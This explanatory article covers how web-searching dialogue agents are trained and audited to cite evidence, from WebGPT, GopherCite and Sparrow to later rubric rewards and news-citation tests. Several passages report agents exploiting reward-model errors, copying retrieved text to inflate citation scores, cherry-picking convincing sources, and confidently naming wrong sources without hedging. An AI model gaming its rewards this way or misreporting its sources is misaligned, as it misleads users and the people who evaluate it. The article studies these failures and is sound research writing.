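# Whether citing web evidence makes dialogue agents more trustworthy, and when they cite forums

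## How an agent searches, answers and cites

A dialogue agent is a language model that converses with a user over several turns. Many dialogue agents, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can query a search engine before they answer and cite what they find. Retrieval means fetching pages or passages and giving them to the model before it answers. A citation is a link or quotation attached to a statement as evidence. Developers add retrieval so that an agent can answer questions about events after its training, and citations so that a user can check the answer without researching it from scratch. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow (2022) were among the first such systems, and commercial agents still follow much the same steps.

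### Four terms from machine learning

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, and that training rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not they were right.

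A reward model is a second model that developers train to score answers. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the answers people prefer tend to score higher. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) converts the scores of two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into a predicted probability that people will prefer A, which is 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). If A scores one point higher than B, that probability is about 73%.

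Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such scores to change the language model itself. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because otherwise the model can end up producing only one kind of high-scoring answer.

Reranking does not change the language model. The system samples several answers to the same question, scores each with the reward model and shows the user the highest-scoring one. This takes extra computing time on every question, whereas reinforcement learning takes it only during training.

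Both methods optimise for human judges' approval, so neither can train the agent to prefer true answers to false ones when the judges cannot tell them apart.

### From the question to the citation

The developers' guide to Anthropic's *Web search tool* contains a short worked example in which a user asks the company's model, Claude, when the American mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The question is very easy, which makes it a good one for seeing how searching, answering and citing fit together.

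The agent first has to decide whether to search at all. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of deciding, both tried in developing Sparrow. The conversation was laid out as a script in which search queries had their own turns. In simpler versions of the agent, the language model estimated which label was more likely to come next, "Search Query" or "Agent", and the system continued with the more likely one. Sparrow itself drafted some replies with a search and some without, and the reward models' scores determined which kind the user saw. For Claude, Anthropic lists recent events, prices and facts that may have changed as reasons to search, and established facts and the fundamentals of science as reasons to answer directly. A birth date is surely an established fact, yet Claude searches for it in the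 example, so the two lists are not sharply separated. Many medical questions could fall under either. If the agent wrongly skips the search, the user gets an answer from training that may be out of date or false, with no source attached to check it against.

The agent then sends a search query, here "claude shannon birth date". Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, passed the user's question to Google Search unchanged. This can work for single questions but breaks down in conversation. One Sparrow user, discussing the International Space Station, asked "What do they do up there?", and a useful query has to name the astronauts. The wording of a query also affects the results. Someone who asks how long antibiotics take to cure flu wrongly assumes that they do, and a query that repeats this assumption will tend to find pages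 that make the same mistake. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions implicit in a question.

The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the agent receives some of their text, though the amount varies widely. Sparrow used a single fragment of up to 500 characters, taken from around the search engine's snippet. GopherCite could read about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a page. According to OpenAI, its current reasoning models can run a search, open a page and look for a phrase within it. Claude can write and run a small program that filters the results before the model reads them. Failures at this step are hard to see from outside. The engine may miss the page with the right answer or rank a popular page above an accurate one, and a short fragment may end just before a sentence that retracts the claim. The agent can't recover the missing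 information later unless it searches again.

The agent picks a passage from the retrieved text to rely on. Two early question-answering systems, WebGPT and GopherCite, had mechanical safeguards to ensure that quotations were exact. WebGPT had a command for quoting, and the system stored the quotation, with the page's title and domain, only if those exact words appeared on the open page. GopherCite's designers restricted the model's output while it was quoting so that it could produce only text from the retrieved documents. These safeguards do not stop an agent from quoting a joke, a line from a novel or a withdrawn recommendation as evidence. Some true statements also have no passage to quote. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupations to establish. An agent rewarded for quoting is at a disadvantage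 with such a statement and will do better with a related one that somebody has written down, even if it is false.

When the agent then writes the answer, it can overstate a passage, combine two passages into a claim that neither contains, or add a detail from its training. In Anthropic's example, Claude answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. Anthropic limits quoted text to 150 characters, and this quotation includes Shannon's dates of birth and death but cuts off partway through his professions, without mentioning Petoskey. The town may well appear further down the Wikipedia page, but a reader who looks only at the quotation can confirm only the date of birth.

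Some systems rerank candidate replies at this stage. Sparrow generated eight candidates, four without searching and four from two search queries with two results each. The user received the reply with the highest combined score for human preference and for following DeepMind's rules of conduct, so reranking also decided whether the user saw any evidence. GopherCite added abstention, replying "I don't know" if the best score fell below a set threshold. Its reward model received the answer and the chosen quotation but not the rest of the page, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as the user. It therefore could not lower an answer's score for a contradiction elsewhere on the page.

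Finally, the system attaches the citations. Google uses character positions to link each one to a specific part of the answer. In its example, a sentence about Spain winning the 2024 European football championship has a link to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, on Spain's record number of titles, has a link to UEFA, the sport's European governing body. A citation can be attached to the wrong sentence, or to a sentence with two claims when the page supports only one. OpenAI gives developers the cited pages and, separately, a list of every page the model consulted, which is often longer. A user who sees only the citations cannot tell what the agent retrieved and left out.

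It is tempting to read a citation as the reason for the answer. In GopherCite the model wrote the answer first and the quotation afterwards, which splits the probability of the whole output into two factors:

P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

Here *c* stands for the retrieved documents. The model had access to them throughout, so they could also shape the answer, but the second factor selects a quotation for a claim the model has already written. Menick and colleagues therefore did not try to guarantee that the evidence describes why the model produced the claim. Readers can look up the cited passage, but the claim may have come from elsewhere.

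### Five questions about a citation

"Is the citation good?" bundles together several questions, and they need different amounts of work.

| Question | What it takes to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | Opening the link |
| Does the page support the statement? | Reading the cited text beside the statement |
| Is the source reliable? | Knowing how often pages of that kind are right about that kind of question |
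| Does the page represent the evidence as a whole? | Reading what the agent did not cite |
| Is the statement true? | Knowing the facts, whatever the cited page contains |

A program can test whether a cited page exists. Judging whether the page supports an answer takes a careful reader but no expert, which is a large part of why developers like to train on these judgments. Menick and colleagues told their raters to call an answer supported if the evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, and not supported if they happened to know the answer was false. With that instruction, a doctor and a layman can give opposite verdicts on the same answer and quotation. A cleaner definition ignores what the reader already knows and counts a statement as supported if the cited text, assumed to be true, is enough to convince a reader of it. The text itself may still be wrong. Plausibility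 is a weaker standard, met by any reasonable, on-topic reply that could be true, even without evidence.

The names of published tests can be misleading. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checks whether the link works, whether the page is relevant to the topic, and whether the text retrieved from the source supports the claim. The third check is called "Fact Check", but a claim passes even if the source is wrong, as long as the agent reported it accurately.

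The easiest of the five questions to forget is whether a page represents the evidence as a whole, because the answer isn't on the page. Cherry-picking means citing evidence that favours a claim while leaving out evidence against it. A citation to a real study in a respectable journal can fully support a claim and still mislead if several later teams failed to get the same result.

Suppose a user asks an agent, "I've had the flu for two days. Would antibiotics help me get over it faster?" The agent searches and finds a post on a forum, a site such as Reddit or Quora where users publish without editorial checking. The poster says he took leftover amoxicillin when he had flu and was well in two days, and that antibiotics definitely speed up recovery. The agent answers, "Yes, antibiotics can help you recover from flu faster," and links to the post. Glaese and colleagues did not block forums in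 Sparrow, so Sparrow could have retrieved a post like this one.

The link opens, so the page exists. The post also supports the statement, since its author makes exactly that claim. But the citation is unreliable, because the author saw only one illness and one recovery. He cannot know how quickly he would have recovered without the pills, and he may never have had a test to show that it was flu. Thousands of similar posts would have the same weakness, because most people get over flu on their own and some will have taken something just before they recovered. Such posts have a poor record on whether a drug works, even when their authors are honest.

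The post also does not represent the evidence. The statement is false because antibiotics act on bacteria, and a virus causes flu. Standard medical guidance is that antibiotics do nothing for flu itself, and an agent that had retrieved a health service's page on flu would have found this. Doctors do prescribe antibiotics when a bacterial infection such as pneumonia follows the flu, but the user did not ask about that and the answer did not mention it.

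Careful wording would only partly repair the answer. "One forum member reports recovering in two days after taking amoxicillin" is supported, and it accurately describes what somebody wrote. But the user asked whether to take antibiotics, and will probably read it as a yes. The reworded answer still omits the evidence against taking them.

The answer to one of the five questions does not determine the answer to another, though a reliable source does make truth more likely. An anonymous post may be correct and a medical journal wrong, and an agent may state something true but cite a page that has nothing to do with it.

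### Trustworthy and trusted

An agent is trustworthy if its answers are right and users can check that they are, and it is trusted if users believe it. A designer can increase either trustworthiness or trust without changing the other.

Citations are liable to increase users' trust in an answer even when the answer is bad. Google says that showing sources in its search tool will "build user trust", which is a claim about what users believe. Nakano and colleagues recognized early that citations make an agent's answers look more authoritative, and that people already tend to defer to automated systems, which psychologists call automation bias. The user who asked about flu may well have believed the answer more readily because it came with a link. If he had opened the link, he might have noticed that the source was one man's recollection and gone to ask a pharmacist. A citation can therefore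 make a bad answer more convincing unless the reader checks the source.

A citation also makes an answer only partly checkable. With a link, anyone can check whether the page exists and, with a few minutes' reading, whether it supports the statement. The link helps much less in judging whether the source is reliable, and hardly at all in finding evidence the agent left out.

Whether citing web evidence makes dialogue agents more trustworthy therefore depends on two things: whether agents that search and cite give true answers more often than agents that do not, and whether their citations let users tell true answers from false ones, so that users believe the true ones more and the false ones less. If citations only made users more likely to believe any answer, true or false, they would not meet either criterion.

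To explain when agents cite forums, we need to know how a page of doubtful reliability gets through every step, from the search engine's ranking to the choice of passage and the final scoring, and for which questions this happens most. How reliable a forum is depends on the question. A forum thread is a bad source on whether antibiotics shorten flu, but a thread full of owners may be the best source on whether a particular dishwasher rattles after a year, and an agent that refused to cite it would serve the user worse.

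## Training an agent to support its answers with evidence

Developers who train an agent on human feedback need people who can tell better answers from worse ones, and few people can do this for factual questions. A rater comparing two explanations of how vaccines work has to know immunology or spend an hour researching it, and raters who research it separately may disagree. Nakano and colleagues had the agent, WebGPT, do this research instead. It had to collect passages while it browsed, and raters judged how well those passages supported its claims.

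WebGPT's developers expected references to make ratings more accurate, because comparing a claim with a passage takes no expertise. They also expected less noise, because it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for this comparison than for judging an arbitrary claim. Raters should then agree more often, and the developers should need fewer ratings. Two WebGPT raters still agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time, although most raters had a university degree and all had passed a paid trial. Showing how much the references helped would require comparing this figure with the agreement rate of a second group of raters working without them.

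### Learning to browse from people

WebGPT began as GPT-3, a language model that could only continue a text. OpenAI built a text-based browser for it. At each step, the model received a summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and its past actions, and had to reply with one command. It could search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. When it stopped, or reached a limit on actions or quoted text, it wrote its answer from the question and the quotations it had collected.

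GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so people had to demonstrate them. Contractors used a graphical version of the browser to answer about 6,200 questions, spending roughly 15 minutes on each. About 92% of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict the contractors' commands and answers, a method called behaviour cloning.

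A model that copies contractors is unlikely to do much better than they do. Nakano and colleagues then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used some 16,000 of them to train a reward model. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, a method called reranking, judges preferred its choice to a single answer from the cloned model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning 58% of the time, and combining the two methods gave little benefit over reranking alone. Reranking probably did better partly because 64 attempts visit many more websites, and the reward model can compare what they found. Reinforcement learning also seemed more prone to exploiting errors in the reward model.

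The best system used the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and reranked 64 answers. Judges preferred its answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. The comparison is fair because both sets of answers had references and were judged by the same detailed criteria. The result suggests that the human ratings improved the answers beyond what imitation alone could achieve.

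In the better-known comparison, judges preferred WebGPT's answer to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. This result doesn't measure the value of citations, because OpenAI removed WebGPT's references to match the Reddit answers, which seldom have any. OpenAI used a new group of judges for this comparison and gave them much shorter instructions. Many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies, so the Reddit answers are a weaker standard than the demonstrators' answers.

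WebGPT learned mostly from questions that people had asked on a forum, but it could not cite the largest forums. OpenAI removed all links to Reddit and Quora from the model's browser to keep the test fair by preventing it from copying existing answers, not because of the sites' reliability. As a result, WebGPT could not learn from its training when a thread on either site is good evidence.

### Writing the quotation into the answer

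DeepMind's GopherCite wrote each answer as a single string with three parts: a claim in angle brackets, the title of a document in round brackets and a quotation from that document in square brackets. A program could separate the parts, so raters could judge one passage instead of reading a whole page. The format allowed only one quotation per answer, so it did not suit claims that need several pieces of evidence.

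To avoid the cost of human demonstrations, Menick and colleagues put a few examples of the format into a prompt for Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and had it write tens of thousands of candidate answers. Raters picked out the good ones, which left about 5,000 for the first round of training. That round lasted only 60 updates to the model, to preserve the variety of Gopher's writing. Afterwards the model quoted its source exactly about 75% of the time on its own, and the restriction on its output while quoting made the remaining quotes exact.

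Raters then compared answers from the best current model, and the researchers used the ratings to retrain both the language model and the reward model. The improved system produced the next batch of answers to compare. The researchers ran this cycle four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions needing longer explanations. To keep the ratings consistent, they took training data only from raters who had agreed with the researchers' own preferences on at least 85% of a set of test items.

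The final reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. It had two tasks, and its training error was the average of the errors on each:

error = ½ × (error in predicting which answer the rater preferred) + ½ × (error in predicting whether the answer was both supported and plausible)

The second half is called an auxiliary loss, an extra prediction task that helps a model learn its main one. It probably helped because it gave the reward model direct information about whether the quotation supported the answer, whereas people prefer answers for many reasons. One rater remarked that it was hard to say which of two answers was more credible when they gave much the same information, and the preferences often depended on how an answer was organised.

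The main measure was the share of answers that raters found both supported and plausible. The researchers used questions from ELI5 and from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions that people typed into Google.

| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on good examples, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| With reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
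| Trained on good examples, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 75% | 67% |

Most of the improvement came from using a reward model to select the best of many answers. On Natural Questions, this raised the score from 50% to 80% without changing the model that wrote the answers. Answers and passages chosen by people scored 84% on the same questions, so there was little room for further improvement. Reinforcement learning improved the score for a single answer but slightly lowered the best-of-many score on Natural Questions, perhaps because it made the candidates more alike and left the reward model less to choose from.

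The main results, 80% and 67%, come from small, filtered sets of 115 and 121 questions and have margins of error of six or seven points. The ELI5 set includes only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link. Those questions tend to be clearer and easier to answer from a source, so the system would probably have scored below 67% on ELI5 as a whole.

An answer could meet one of the two criteria, plausibility and support, and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit to do so, and quoted a list of strawberry trivia containing that statement. Raters marked the reply as supported but not plausible, because it does not answer the question.

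Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to the human-chosen answer and passage 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions, and to the top Reddit answer 42.9% of the time on ELI5. The ELI5 figure is not comparable to WebGPT's 69%, because GopherCite was compared only with Reddit answers that included links, which are better than average, and because the two studies used different raters and presented the answers differently.

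### Making the search part of the conversation

DeepMind's Sparrow held conversations, unlike WebGPT and GopherCite. Glaese and colleagues built it on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Search queries were turns in the transcript, and each returned a single short fragment of web text. Because the model wrote the queries, training could improve them in the same way as its replies.

Raters read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of four replies to continue it. Two replies had no evidence, and two came from agents that had searched the web, with the text they found shown beside the reply. Each choice therefore gave information about the reply, the search query and whether evidence was useful at that point. The chosen reply was added to the conversation before the next comparison. When training the reward model, the researchers also added a reply from an unrelated conversation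 to each comparison to teach the model to score off-topic replies low.

During reinforcement learning, Sparrow generated the user's questions as well as its own search queries and replies, and the better exchanges became starting points for later ones. Other conversations started from ELI5 questions, earlier conversations between people and the agent, or questions that another model had generated to provoke bad behaviour. The reward for replies depended on predicted human preference and on following DeepMind's 23 rules of conduct, with smaller terms for brevity and correct format. Search queries received only the preference reward.

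When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply supported and plausible in 78% of 220 cases. A prompted version of Chinchilla that searched on every turn, without any of this training, scored 61%. Training doesn't account for the full 17-point gap, because the always-searching version had to answer every turn from whatever the search returned, while Sparrow could reply without evidence when its search results were poor. Prompted models that chose when to search scored 70%, or 71% if they also picked the best of eight replies as Sparrow did. Compared with that 71%, training added about seven points. A version trained only on examples of good replies, which also picked the best of eight, scored 76%. With a few hundred ratings, the two-point gap between it and Sparrow could easily be chance.

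Glaese and colleagues also compared Sparrow with GopherCite on GopherCite's own ELI5 questions, requiring Sparrow to search every time. Raters found 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's supported and plausible, a difference well within the margin of error. GopherCite had scored 67% in its original evaluation, which used the same questions and method, so a support score from a single round of ratings can move by several points for reasons unrelated to the agent. Raters also preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, even though Sparrow did no better on support.

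### What the raters judged and what the reward model learned

The raters of all three systems answered several questions about each answer, but the reward models learned from only some of them.

| System | What raters had to judge | What the reward model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | How trustworthy is each reference? How well supported and how relevant is each claim? Which answer has less unsupported or irrelevant information? Which is more coherent? Which is more useful overall? | Only the overall judgement |
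| GopherCite | Is the answer a plausible reply? Does the quotation support it? Which answer is better? | The preference, and whether the answer was both supported and plausible |
| Sparrow | Should the agent search here? Is each reply plausible? Does its evidence support it or, if it has none, could facts from the internet support it? Which reply is best? | The preference, whether replies with evidence were both supported and plausible, and whether all the replies were poor |

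Only WebGPT's raters had to judge whether a source was reliable. Under their instructions, a claim was supported if it was common knowledge or had a *reliable* reference, and unsupported information was the most serious fault when choosing the better answer. An answer that relied on a dubious site should therefore have tended to lose. But the reward model was trained only on which answer won, so it had to infer from thousands of comparisons whether the source, the reasoning or the style had made an answer lose.

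Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model to predict some of the other judgements too, but this did not make it significantly better at predicting which answer people would prefer. That is weak evidence against using ratings of sources. For most of the project, raters had to complete the detailed steps on only 10% of comparisons, so there may have been too few of these ratings to learn from. Success was also measured by agreement with raters' preferences. If raters often overlooked unreliable sources, a reward model could become better at recognising them without improving on that measure.

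GopherCite's raters could use the document's title to judge whether a passage was relevant, but they were not asked separately whether it was reliable. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that their system treated whatever Google returned as trustworthy. Sparrow's raters were not asked separately about reliability either. A sceptical rater might still have marked a forum post as unconvincing, which would have lowered its score, but a more trusting rater would have marked it as convincing and raised its score.

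Raters and reward models judged the quoted passage without the rest of the web to compare it with. Suppose an agent writes two candidate answers to the earlier question about antibiotics and flu, one quoting the man who took amoxicillin and the other quoting a health service. If a rater picks the second, the reward model learns something useful about sources. If both candidates quote forum posts, the rater can only say which post is more convincing, and the better-written one will probably win. The health service's page affects the reward only if a candidate quotes it. WebGPT's developers recognised that their procedure gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, and they expected the problem to grow as models became more capable.

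### Replacing the rater with a calculation

A WebGPT comparison took a person about ten minutes. Researchers have since looked for rewards that a computer can calculate, and one of the simplest uses the language model's own probabilities. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, worked with a model that answers questions about a long document and cites sentences from it by number. To score a citation, they removed the cited sentences from the document and measured how much less likely the model became to write the same statement. They then kept only the cited sentences and measured how likely the statement remained. A good citation should be necessary, so that removing it makes the statement less likely, and sufficient, so that the statement stays likely with nothing else to go on. When the two measures are added, the probability given the full document cancels out:

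reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | document without the cited sentences)

If the statement is 20 times as likely with only the cited sentences as with everything else, the reward is log 20, or about 3. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero.

Chuang and colleagues' method generates an answer, then samples up to ten alternative citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model to prefer the winning citations, so that it would not have to search for them each time. The winners tended to be slightly longer, so the model could have learned simply to cite more text. To prevent this, the researchers padded the shorter losing citations with random sentences from nearby. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the results by citation F1, which combines how fully the citations support the statements with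 how many of the citations are relevant. Selection alone raised the score from 73.8 to 77.5, training alone raised it to 77.9, and the two together raised it to 79.1.

This reward does not account for source reliability. The forum post about amoxicillin would probably score high as a citation for "antibiotics speed up recovery from flu", because a model is unlikely to write that sentence without the post and likely to write it with the post alone. The reward also compares only citations for the same statement, so it cannot lead the model to drop the statement. SelfCite is useful for matching a statement to the text it came from, but a developer would need another method to decide whether that text is reliable enough to use.

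### Rubrics for research agents

A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Comparing two such reports as a whole is slow and imprecise, so developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria that a second language model checks one at a time. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used rubrics to train an open research agent with 8 billion parameters. The judge gives an answer 0, ½ or 1 on each criterion, and the total is

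score = (sum of weight × mark over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. If an answer fully meets one criterion of weight 1, half meets another of weight 1, and fully commits a fault of weight −1, it scores (1 + ½ − 1) ÷ 2, or 0.25.

Each question has its own criteria. Before training, a language model reads the results of a web search on the question and writes an initial list. During training, it also reads several of the agent's attempts and adds criteria that separate the better ones from the worse. These new criteria can penalise tricks that nobody anticipated, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which all but guarantees that the agent's citations match its statements but produces a poor report.

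Searching the web before writing the criteria makes them more concrete. In a check by Shao and colleagues, 56% of the initial criteria required specific content, compared with 22% when the model wrote them from memory. But web pages then help define what counts as a good answer. If the first results for a question repeat a common mistake, training could reward the agent for repeating it too. This seems to be uncommon. A language model that checked the specific claims in the initial criteria rated 97% of them as factual, though it might share some of the same misconceptions.

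This reward can account for the reliability of sources only if the model writing the criteria includes a criterion for it. That model's general instructions are to find whatever best distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and they do not mention sources. It could list "relies on anonymous posts for medical claims" as a fault if one attempt did so and another did not. But the training procedure discards new criteria on which all the attempts score the same. If every attempt relied on such posts, it would discard this criterion, and the agent would get no signal to look elsewhere when it most needed one.

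DR Tulu also had a separate reward for citations that support the relevant claims, but only during the first 650 steps of training. The researchers split one run in two and continued one branch with this reward and the other without it. The results were similar, and they concluded that the rubrics were responsible for most of the improvement. Over four sets of research questions, the average score rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. On the set about scientific literature, where the score includes citation quality, it rose from 72.3 to 88.3. These gains are encouraging for anyone who can't afford many human raters, but the scores also come from language models applying rubrics, and an agent trained to satisfy one such judge may have an advantage with another.

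*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) combined a rubric for citations with a check on whether the final answer is right. The agents trained on artificial puzzles that take several searches to solve, such as identifying a person from a chain of clues about other people and places. A program built each puzzle from a database, so the correct answer was known. Many developers had rewarded agents only for the correct answer, but an agent can guess that from the last clue or two and ignore the rest.

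Their method breaks the puzzle into single facts and gives credit for a fact only if it passes three checks. The agent's final response has to name the people, places or things involved. The pages it cites have to support the fact. And the fact has to connect to the final answer through other supported facts, which stops the agent from collecting credit for true but irrelevant findings. The agent can have at most 20 citations counted, so that it cannot win by citing everything. The reward for each attempt is

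*R* = 0.7 × *A* + 0.3 × *A* × *F*

where *A* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *F* is the share of facts that earned credit, divided by the highest share among the attempts at the same puzzle. A correct answer with half as many credited facts as the best attempt gets 0.85. A wrong answer gets nothing, however well the agent cites it.

Multiplying by *A* limits credit for supported facts to correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave this credit to wrong answers too, their smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. Raising the citation weight from 0.3 to 0.5 also lowered accuracy on all four of their tests. An agent can evidently learn to gather well-supported facts at the expense of solving the problem.

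Rewarding an agent only for correct answers can weaken the evidence it cites. In one analysis, each question broke down into about ten facts, and the larger agent's cited pages supported an average of 6.2 of them before reinforcement learning. Training on correct answers alone reduced this to 5.3, while a combined reward for correct answers and citations raised it to 6.6. The choice of reward also affected accuracy when the agents could read and write twice as much text as in training. On BrowseComp, the agent scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning, 18.9% after training only on correct answers, and 24.8% after training with the combined reward. Even developers who care only about correct answers therefore have a reason to reward citations.

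This reward has no term for source reliability either, but unlike the others it compares the agent's answer with a correct answer that does not depend on the cited pages. This gives the agent an indirect reason to avoid sources that lead to wrong answers. The agent still earns as much for citing a forum thread as for citing an encyclopedia if the thread has the right facts. The method needs questions with short, known answers, and Zhang and colleagues note that it may not transfer directly to open-ended questions. Their agents improved on a test of long research reports, but most people who ask an agent about their health, their money or the news do so because they have no answer to check it against.

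## Testing whether the citations support the answer

An agent can score well in training and still cite pages that do not support what it writes. To test for this, developers and outside researchers audit the finished agent by asking it a set of questions and comparing each cited sentence with the page it cites.

### How to audit an answer

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, set out a procedure whose two main measures are still in use. The auditors first split the answer into statements. Liu and colleagues counted each sentence as one statement, partly because linguists have no clear definition of a single claim. Long sentences are therefore more likely to fail. If a sentence contains four facts and the cited pages support only three, the whole sentence fails.

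The auditors then drop statements that need no checking. Liu and colleagues kept every statement about the outside world, even "The sky is blue", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They dropped questions to the user, commands, and the agent's remarks about itself, but few sentences fall into these groups.

Next, the auditors judge whether each citation gives full, partial or no support. They ask whether the sentence would be accurate if it began with "According to this page". They read the sentence in context, because a sentence like "Yes, it is wrong" is unclear without the question it answers. If a sentence has several citations, they also judge whether the cited pages together fully support it.

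Citation recall is the share of checkable statements that their citations fully support:

citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ statements that need checking

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to:

citation precision = (*F* + *P*) ÷ *N*

Here *N* is the number of citations in the answer and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *P* is the number that partly support their statement, counted only if the statement's citations fully support it together and none of them does so alone. An agent can therefore combine two pages to support a statement without lowering its score, but it gets no credit for adding a partly supporting page to a statement that another page already fully supports.

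Either measure is easy to raise at the expense of the other. An agent that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall and very low precision, and one that cited only its safest sentence would have the reverse. Citation F1 combines the two:

citation F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This is their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower number than an ordinary average does.

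If an agent answers a question about flu in three sentences and then asks whether the user wants advice on easing a cough, the auditors exclude the follow-up question and judge the three sentences.

| Sentence | Cited page | What the page supports | Do the citations fully support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus causes flu. | A | All of it | Yes |
| The fever usually passes within a week, but tiredness can last longer. | B | Only the part about fever | Yes, B and C together |
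| | C | Only the part about tiredness | |
| Antibiotics speed up recovery if you start them on the first day. | D | Only that antibiotics speed up recovery | No |

The citations fully support two of the three sentences, so recall is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Page A gives full support, and B and C count as partly supporting citations. D does not count, because its sentence is still unsupported. Precision is (1 + 2) ÷ 4, or 75%, and F1 is 71%.

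Page D is the forum post by the man who took leftover amoxicillin. If the agent deletes "if you start them on the first day", the post supports the whole sentence and all three scores rise to 100%. The sentence is still false, so an agent can improve its scores by following a bad source more closely.

### The first large audit

Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. They asked each one 1,450 questions, including Google searches, Reddit questions, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

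| System | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat often gave no citations and pulled the average recall down a long way. The other three systems averaged 65%.

Bing Chat's high citation precision came partly from copying. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited. Its citations therefore supported what it wrote, even though it had not answered the question. This may help explain why raters found the systems with more precise citations slightly less useful.

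The scores also depended on the questions. Average recall was 58.5% on Google searches that a passage of Wikipedia could answer, but only 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that systems write unsupported sentences when the search finds no page with a direct answer. A developer should audit an agent on the questions its own users ask, because a good score on simple factual questions is weak evidence of how it will do on harder ones.

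Newer systems have replaced all four, so these percentages are out of date. Later studies have used different tasks and scoring rules, which makes it hard to measure progress since 2023.

### Two tests on news

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight search tools in February 2025, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

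The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but only 15 of its answers included any hedging, and it never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

These error rates do not measure citation precision, because the tools had to find one particular article, whereas an agent answering an ordinary question can cite any page that supports its answer. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and the researchers ran each query only once. Still, most of these tools guessed when they could not find a source, when they should have declined to name one.

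The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested whole answers for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant issues in 31% of all answers.

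Gemini accounts for much of that 31%. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The other three average 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used phrases such as "according to Radio France" but linked to a different organisation or gave no link. The journalists had asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which may have encouraged this, so Gemini may do it less often for ordinary users.

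The 31% is also not comparable with Liu and colleagues' figures. The EBU's sourcing category covers missing and unsuitable sources as well as unsupported claims, and its ratings apply to whole answers, which fail more often than single citations. If an answer has ten citations, each with an independent 5% chance of being bad, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is bad.

The journalists were well placed to notice when an assistant misreported their own organisation's work, but they also had a stake in the results. One participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright.

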